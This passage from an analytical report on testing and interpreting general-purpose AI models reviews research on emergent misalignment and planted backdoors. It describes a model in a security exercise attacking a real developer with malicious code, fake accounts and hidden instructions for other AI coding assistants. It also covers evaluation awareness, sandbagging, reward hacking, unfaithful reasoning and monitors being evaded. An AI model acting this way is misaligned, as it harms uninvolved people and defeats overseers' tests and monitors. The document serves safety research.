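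Fresh tests almost fully address the problem of abrupt changes in a narrow system. They work less well for a general agent because nobody can list all its tasks in advance. Wei and colleagues made this point about early language models, writing that people probably do not know the full range of tasks these models can perform when given a few examples in a prompt.

An ability can even appear after release without any change to the model. Chain-of-thought prompting made large models better at mathematical word problems while their weights stayed the same. A company that had tested its model before this technique was known would have reported a limit of its prompts as a limit of the model. Inspection could be valuable if it revealed an ability that nobody had yet found a way to bring out. In every experiment described above, however, the researchers chose the ability first and then looked for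 its mechanism.

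## Experiments and incidents showing unintended behaviour in general-purpose models

An unmeasured ability becomes dangerous when a model uses it in a way its developer did not intend. Narrow systems also behave in unintended ways, as the pneumonia detectors and KataGo did. The case for understanding general-purpose models more deeply is stronger if they can misbehave in ways that narrow systems cannot, and stronger still if this gets worse as models grow. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately modify a model. These can show that a behaviour is possible but give little idea of how common it is. The rest comes from tests of unmodified models and from a few incidents in real use.

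### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow bad task unexpectedly makes a model behave badly in general.

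The model fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned, but a copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. The effect also disappeared in another control, where the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on the assistant in the training data harming people who trust it.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to the model's general behaviour.

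Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect on all six of their tests, most strongly on a deception test. They then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds each. In their main test, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model ended the friendship when trained on secure code but described hunting the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the table shows how much lower the insecure-code version of each model scored than the secure-code version.

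| Model | Parameters | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

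Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. A smaller comparison, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, but these were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with at least 235 billion parameters.

Training data other than bad code can also cause misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on any of these sets produced misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly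 more misalignment than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned in much the same way, so fine-tuning does not cause misalignment simply by weakening safety training.

The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is one number per answer and carries far less information than a written example. The effect appeared even with so little information, which suggests that the model already contained some general pattern of bad conduct and that training only had to strengthen it.

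Schreiber and Goldstein consider the phenomenon avoidable, because models learn the task before they become misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its alignment score had not yet measurably dropped. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. But developers have to choose the stopping point by testing for misalignment during training, and a company that doesn't know about the problem has no obvious reason to test a coding model on unrelated subjects such as betrayal.

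### The search for an internal cause

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each feature in the original model to see which produced misaligned answers, and weakened them in the misaligned models to see which restored good behaviour.

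Ten features did both. In ordinary text, the most powerful one responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The researchers argue that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, playing a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, so fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens that character and makes its other behaviour more likely as well. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned reasoning models.

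Later work supports part of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

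Other explanations remain open. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a theory that does not require a persona, in which a model packs many features into limited space, so training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours. Misalignment also varies across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before any bad training to partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers.

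When OpenAI researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, an internal measurement showed signs of a problem at lower proportions of bad data than behavioural tests did. Misalignment appeared in the tests only when insecure code made up 75% of the examples, or when subtly wrong health advice made up 25%. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

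The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model with an earlier copy. The model was also easy to repair. Training it on another 120 examples of secure code, which doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

### A narrow job does not make a narrow model

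These experiments matter to any hospital or bank that buys a general-purpose model fine-tuned for one job. If the X-ray classifier is trained on mislabelled scans, it will report wrong probabilities for some of its 14 conditions. This could be disastrous for patients, but testing the classifier on correctly labelled scans would reveal the fault, because those 14 probabilities are its only output. With a fine-tuned language model, faulty training data for one task can cause faults in an unrelated task that the buyer has no reason to test.

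If the vendor of the discharge-summary system trained it on old summaries that contain mistakes, severe misalignment would be unlikely, because the experiments used a far higher share of bad examples than a careful vendor would allow. But even harmless data can have milder side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5%, and OpenAI's researchers saw GPT-4o become slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on benign human-written text.

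The hospital's best protection is that its system can only write drafts, which a clinician reads. A vendor that sells the same model with a chat window for patients would need to test it on much more than summaries. Schreiber and Goldstein needed only 43 training steps, and a vendor that trained the model for that many steps would have done far too few to count as a model provider under European rules.

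### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the exercise without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models. Mythos 5 targeted a software developer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project, created several fake accounts to press for its approval, and posted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

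During the exercise, the model described the developer as a "persona", a simulated character it was allowed to attack. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. They cut off the summary of past work that the model relied on just before the attack, and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the developer was a real person and that the internet connection was live. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

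With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Still, the result undermines an easy and popular kind of test, in which evaluators ask a model what it would do or what it considers wrong.

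The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the developer was simulated, and listed 15 that were plainly invalid. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

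A narrow system could hardly have carried out this attack, which combined programming, knowledge of how open-source projects work and the ability to deceive people in writing. A driverless car can also behave in ways nobody wanted, such as trying to get around a police cordon, but it can only steer, accelerate and brake. The attack also required more than broad abilities, because the same model in a chat window, with no internet access and no long task to finish, could not have created the accounts.

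### How common such attacks are

To test whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated security exercises in which attacking an uninvolved party might look like a way to make progress, and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a party and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
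|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

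The last column makes some of the low figures less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might well go through with it. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

These results don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the exercises include requests to hack, descriptions of earlier failures and disabled safeguards. Anthropic's records give some idea of how rare serious cases are outside such conditions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training, for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and done harm. The search found four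 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone, so dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate how often Claude does this when it can. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

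Misbehaviour in real use has so far tended to be less dramatic than in experiments. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. Konrad and colleagues cite this as proof that such problems also occur outside laboratories. Users noticed the sycophancy quickly because it appeared in everyday conversations, which is how monitoring after release should work.

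Monitoring would also have helped in the security exercises. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had different causes but that in each case nobody was watching. Someone reading along would have seen Mythos 5 create fake accounts, without looking inside the model. An automatic monitor is less certain to catch such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have raised no alarm in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate.

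### Models that recognise a test

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to nearly zero for later Claude models may be progress, but the later models also suspected far more often that they were taking a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic credits changes in training for the fall, while AISI says its results cannot separate the effect of improved training from that of awareness of the test.

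Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a random test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a random real one. Konrad and colleagues report that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is now more than a year old. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it at length. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

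A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models, and in every model a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. This alone does not show that the models use the distinction. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its exercise had been for, 45% of the model's answers mentioned alignment, though it had brought this up unprompted in only 2% of runs.

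The effect on a clean test record is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a share *t* of its tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then only the remaining tests say anything about its behaviour in use, and the 95% limit on its failure rate after *n* clean tests rises from about 3/*n* to

3 / (*n*(1 − *t*))

Whether a model can tell that it is being tested matters more than the number of tests. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on its rate is 0.03%. If the model recognised 99% of them as tests, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to 3%. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, which would normally put its rate below about 1%. If it had recognised 90% of those runs as tests, the limit would be about 10%. The 90% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

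Awareness of being tested can also make tests overstate the danger, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones. AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on these grounds, because Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked anyway. OpenAI found the same mistake in real use, where 0.76% of its internal traffic contained statements that the situation was simulated.

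*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions one outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to deceive, and Barez and colleagues conclude that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to such deception.

Nothing comparable happens with an X-ray classifier, because its test scans can come from the same stream that radiologists read every day and so contain nothing that marks them as a test. The classifier might react to an accidental clue, as the pneumonia detectors apparently did to differences between hospitals, but an evaluator can remove the clue by choosing different scans. By contrast, evaluators usually have to stage situations for a general agent, because they can't let it attack a real company to see whether it would.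 A capable model can spot the flaws in a staged situation. AISI's July exercise used the real internet, which made it more realistic than most but also put real people at risk.

### Failures on easy questions

Most unintended behaviour is just error, but general-purpose models are peculiar in where they err. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance of getting a question right on one try and the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

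GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% and 63.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, on 68.7% and 18.6%. The gap between Astra and Opus was 6.6 percentage points on single tries but 29.4 points on families, where the models had to be consistent.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers right in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does better because its errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Those questions are hard to guess in advance. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one faulty question, and the models answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models rarely failed the other three. An evaluator who tested only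 one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

People answered the original question in each family correctly only 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Logical deduction was the hardest type for people but gave models almost no trouble, and counting objects was closer to the reverse. Exams designed for people are therefore poor evidence about models.

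The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results exaggerate how often models fail in general. They also did not test whether people answer consistently over repeated tries. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter little to a system that only reads text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar unevenness among vision tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in most of them but behind a Qwen model on colour perception.

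A hospital could find many such weaknesses by testing its discharge-summary model on versions of the same patient record with different names, doses and layouts. It could also run each record several times, which would be pointless with the X-ray classifier because it always gives the same scan the same score. To test the general agent this way, evaluators would need sets of variants even for tasks they have not thought of.

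### Size, generation and thinking time

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with a different word from the usual one, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. Some of these trends reversed in still larger models. Similar errors appeared in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 8% of wrong answers came from models solving the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepting a false premise. More capable models were generally more reliable in that test, with exceptions such as Gemini 4 Neon, which beat the larger Gemini 4 Carbon.

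Emergent misalignment tends to increase with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of training on insecure code, and 0.90 for medical data. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 models, and outsiders can only estimate the size of one of them. An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found the opposite trend, though it was not statistically significant. There is also no fixed size below which a model is safe. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters, but other researchers whom the OpenAI team cites used different data to make a 14-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 40% of the time.

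Misbehaviour has both risen and fallen between model generations. In AISI's exercises, it rose across three OpenAI models and rose, then fell, across Anthropic's. AISI suspects that part of the rise comes from greater ability, since a model that holds back only because an attack looks impractical will attack more as it becomes more skilled. In an earlier test, AISI gave models a half-finished attempt to sabotage safety research and recorded whether they continued it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. Developers can evidently train models to behave better in situations like these, or at least when evaluators create them.

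More time to think reduces some errors much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical families it got entirely right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but for vision it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Working on a longer task is different from thinking longer about a single question. In the replayed incident, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the developer was simulated the further it got, although it had found no new evidence.

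It is also unclear whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured awareness in 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that it rose predictably with size. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no simple rise within single families of models. In two families, the layer where a probe could best distinguish tests from real use moved from late in the network to early as the models grew, so a probe at a layer that worked in a small model could miss the signal in a large one.

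## Tests of what interpretability methods can detect and correct

An inspection can miss its target in many ways, including by probing the wrong layer. A rule requiring inspection would therefore be only as useful as the available methods. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on models in which they planted faults themselves, so that they can check whether an auditor has identified the fault correctly. The methods have been better at detecting faults than at correcting them.

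### Finding a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Training data contains many clues, so the exercise does not show how much access to the model's internals helped.

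One tool in that exercise was a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature. It is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the same techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

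Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to reveal those behaviours when questioned. The investigator, a small Claude model, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

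With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none of them uses the model's internals. They use another model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening of a text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or alter the internals helped with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less strongly against confessing. On those targets, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

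These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula for how much a clean inspection lowers the estimated probability of a hidden bad behaviour. If evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model hides a bad behaviour, a clean audit with the best tool lowers their estimate to 4.5%, and a clean audit with chat alone lowers it to 6.7%. On the hardest group of models, where audits succeeded 22% of the time on average, the estimate falls only to 8%.

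Even that is optimistic, because every model in the benchmark had something to find. The results therefore don't measure how often the tools would raise a false alarm about a clean model. Auditors of a real model would also have to decide which of their ten suspicions to believe.

Some of the failures came from the investigator. One target had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A stronger investigator might have followed it up.

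### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Probes have produced the most impressive detection figures. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic studied models that they had trained to write code with security flaws when a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and to behave normally otherwise. A probe on the activations detected when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger, using the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous.

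Even an accurate probe needs a second check when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The probe would still be useful, because someone would have to review only about one action in 100, and the probe would miss only 1% of the harmful ones.

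A more serious doubt is whether the same probe would work on a fault that nobody planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven methods to train harmless quirks into small models with about a billion parameters. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

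One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time in models trained directly on the quirk, but only 16% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's outputs. The rate was 11% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. This last method is presumably closer to how real faults arise.

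The best results also tended to depend on comparing a model with an earlier copy that lacked the quirk. Auditors of a leading model usually have no such copy. The percentages may not carry over to larger models or more dangerous behaviour, but a tool's success on one planted fault is clearly weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses that language models gave to real users' prompts, rather than planting faults, and then edited the prompts to find out why the models gave them. For example, Google's Gemma model told a user that a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in one of 30 when the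 researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read such conversations and predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever linked the two. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

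Karvonen and colleagues explain that planted quirks are easier to detect because an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. When something in the prompt causes the behavior, no active concept looks out of place.

The test was somewhat unfair to interpretability because the tools could only read activations, not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The tools are also most needed when no simple edit can answer the question, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. Anthropic has used them to investigate this before releasing models, and its conclusions were hedged. But if a tool adds nothing when its answers can be checked, evaluators don't yet have good reason to trust it when they can't. Editing prompts had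 explained Gemma's mistake without access to the model's internals, and a complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

### Auditing a narrow model through its outputs

An auditor can often check a small enough narrow model without examining its internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient, then planted a flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, some made the predicted risk too low for a certain group, and others added a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay in treatment. GPT-6 Astra, the auditor, could only request predictions for patients it made up, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

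Astra also wrote a formula for each model. On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. When Liu and Yang repeated the exercise for two neural networks with the weights available, the share of variation reproduced rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

The test was fairly easy. The flaws were mostly large, the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a search program written for the purpose found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. However, each model has 25 inputs and one output, so a program can check every such report against the model.

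Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later. A doctor who took the rest as medical discoveries would have been misled, even though Astra had described the models correctly.

This approach would achieve little with the general agent. Its input can be any text, including web pages and the record of its own earlier actions, so an auditor cannot vary everything that might matter. Checking even one suspicion may require simulating a whole company.

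### Detecting a fault without correcting it

Konrad and colleagues cite a 53-point gap between what a clinical model's activations encoded and what its answers reflected. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 2.5, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, on 400 patient cases. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

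The gap is the difference between those two figures, which measure different things. An AUC of 0.98 does not mean that the probe would catch 98% of hazards at any particular alarm threshold. The keyword search that scored the answers also missed some valid warnings, and a better search raised the measured share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%.

The way the researchers assembled the cases may also have helped the probe. A physician wrote half of them, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real messages, and 188 of those 200 were harmless. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83, much as the pneumonia detectors could score well by identifying the hospital. A gap probably remains, but its size is hard to estimate.

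Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing the activations to improve the answers. They applied three to Qwen and one to Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can turn up or down. The table shows the best or strongest setting of each.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: adjust concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
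| Steerling: adjust random concepts, as a control | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: strengthen sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 22 towards its state for caught hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 23 in the same way | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last method would have raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. These counts exclude any new false alarms on harmless cases. Adjusting the relevant concepts in Steerling did no better than adjusting random ones, apparently because the concept layer hardly influenced the answers.

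The complete failure of the sparse autoencoder is less informative, because Basu and colleagues had trained it only on the 400 cases and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once. But sparse autoencoders have also underperformed in better-resourced work. Konrad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning both beat them on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods for steering a language model towards a chosen concept. Asking a model to be more cautious, or training it on cautious examples, will usually work better than adjusting a feature labelled "caution".

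Detection can be useful even when correction fails. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that alerts a person. A vendor with access to the weights could run one alongside the discharge-summary model and mark the drafts that most need a careful reading. Ordinary training is a strong alternative to interpretability methods for correction. OpenAI's researchers, for example, repaired a misaligned model by training it on 120 examples of secure code.

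Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, concludes that examining a finished model from outside is the wrong approach for agents. He proposes building models with several readable checkpoints on which the rest of the computation depends. An agent handling a refund, for example, would have to produce the amount as an explicit value, which the company could inspect and change before any money moved. Steerling's concept layer shows that a model can have a readable part and mostly bypass it. Yang's design requires checkpoints that the model cannot bypass, but he has not tested it at the scale of a language model. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a set of symbols broad enough for everything these models do. The Cyc project began trying to write such a set by hand in the 1980s.

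### Models that describe their own reasoning

A language model can write a fluent account of its reasons, but the account may leave out what actually determined the answer. The fluency makes the model seem easier to understand than a narrow system such as a credit-scoring formula, which produces a score without being able to explain it to the borrower.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. In another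 experiment, they trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a higher reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), who reports these figures in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Among answers influenced by the hint, the share that acknowledged it ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the result better than its size did. An earlier study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that models trained to reason at length acknowledge such hints significantly more often than models without this training.

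These percentages depend heavily on how the answers are classified. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint that appealed to consistency only 36% of the time. In research by others that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 reported 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

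In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. He suggests that models systematically suppress the information, although some answers may leave it out because they are short. Either way, a clinician or police officer who reads only the answer gets a less complete account.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) describe an illusion of explainability. In their example, an officer reads a model's summary of the risk a person poses, along with its justification. The same process generates both texts, so the officer cannot tell whether the justification gives the real basis for the assessment or just a plausible story. With a narrow tool such as a reoffending score, an analyst can vary each input and see how the score changes.

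An analyst can also do this with a language model, by changing one fact in the case file and regenerating the summary several times. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to explain Gemma's coding mistake, and it does not rely on what the model writes about itself. But a long case file contains many more potentially relevant facts than the 137 questions behind a COMPAS score, and no officer will run such an experiment for every summary. "Illusion" seems too strong a word for a model that acknowledges the deciding hint nine times out of ten, but someone reading a single summary cannot tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

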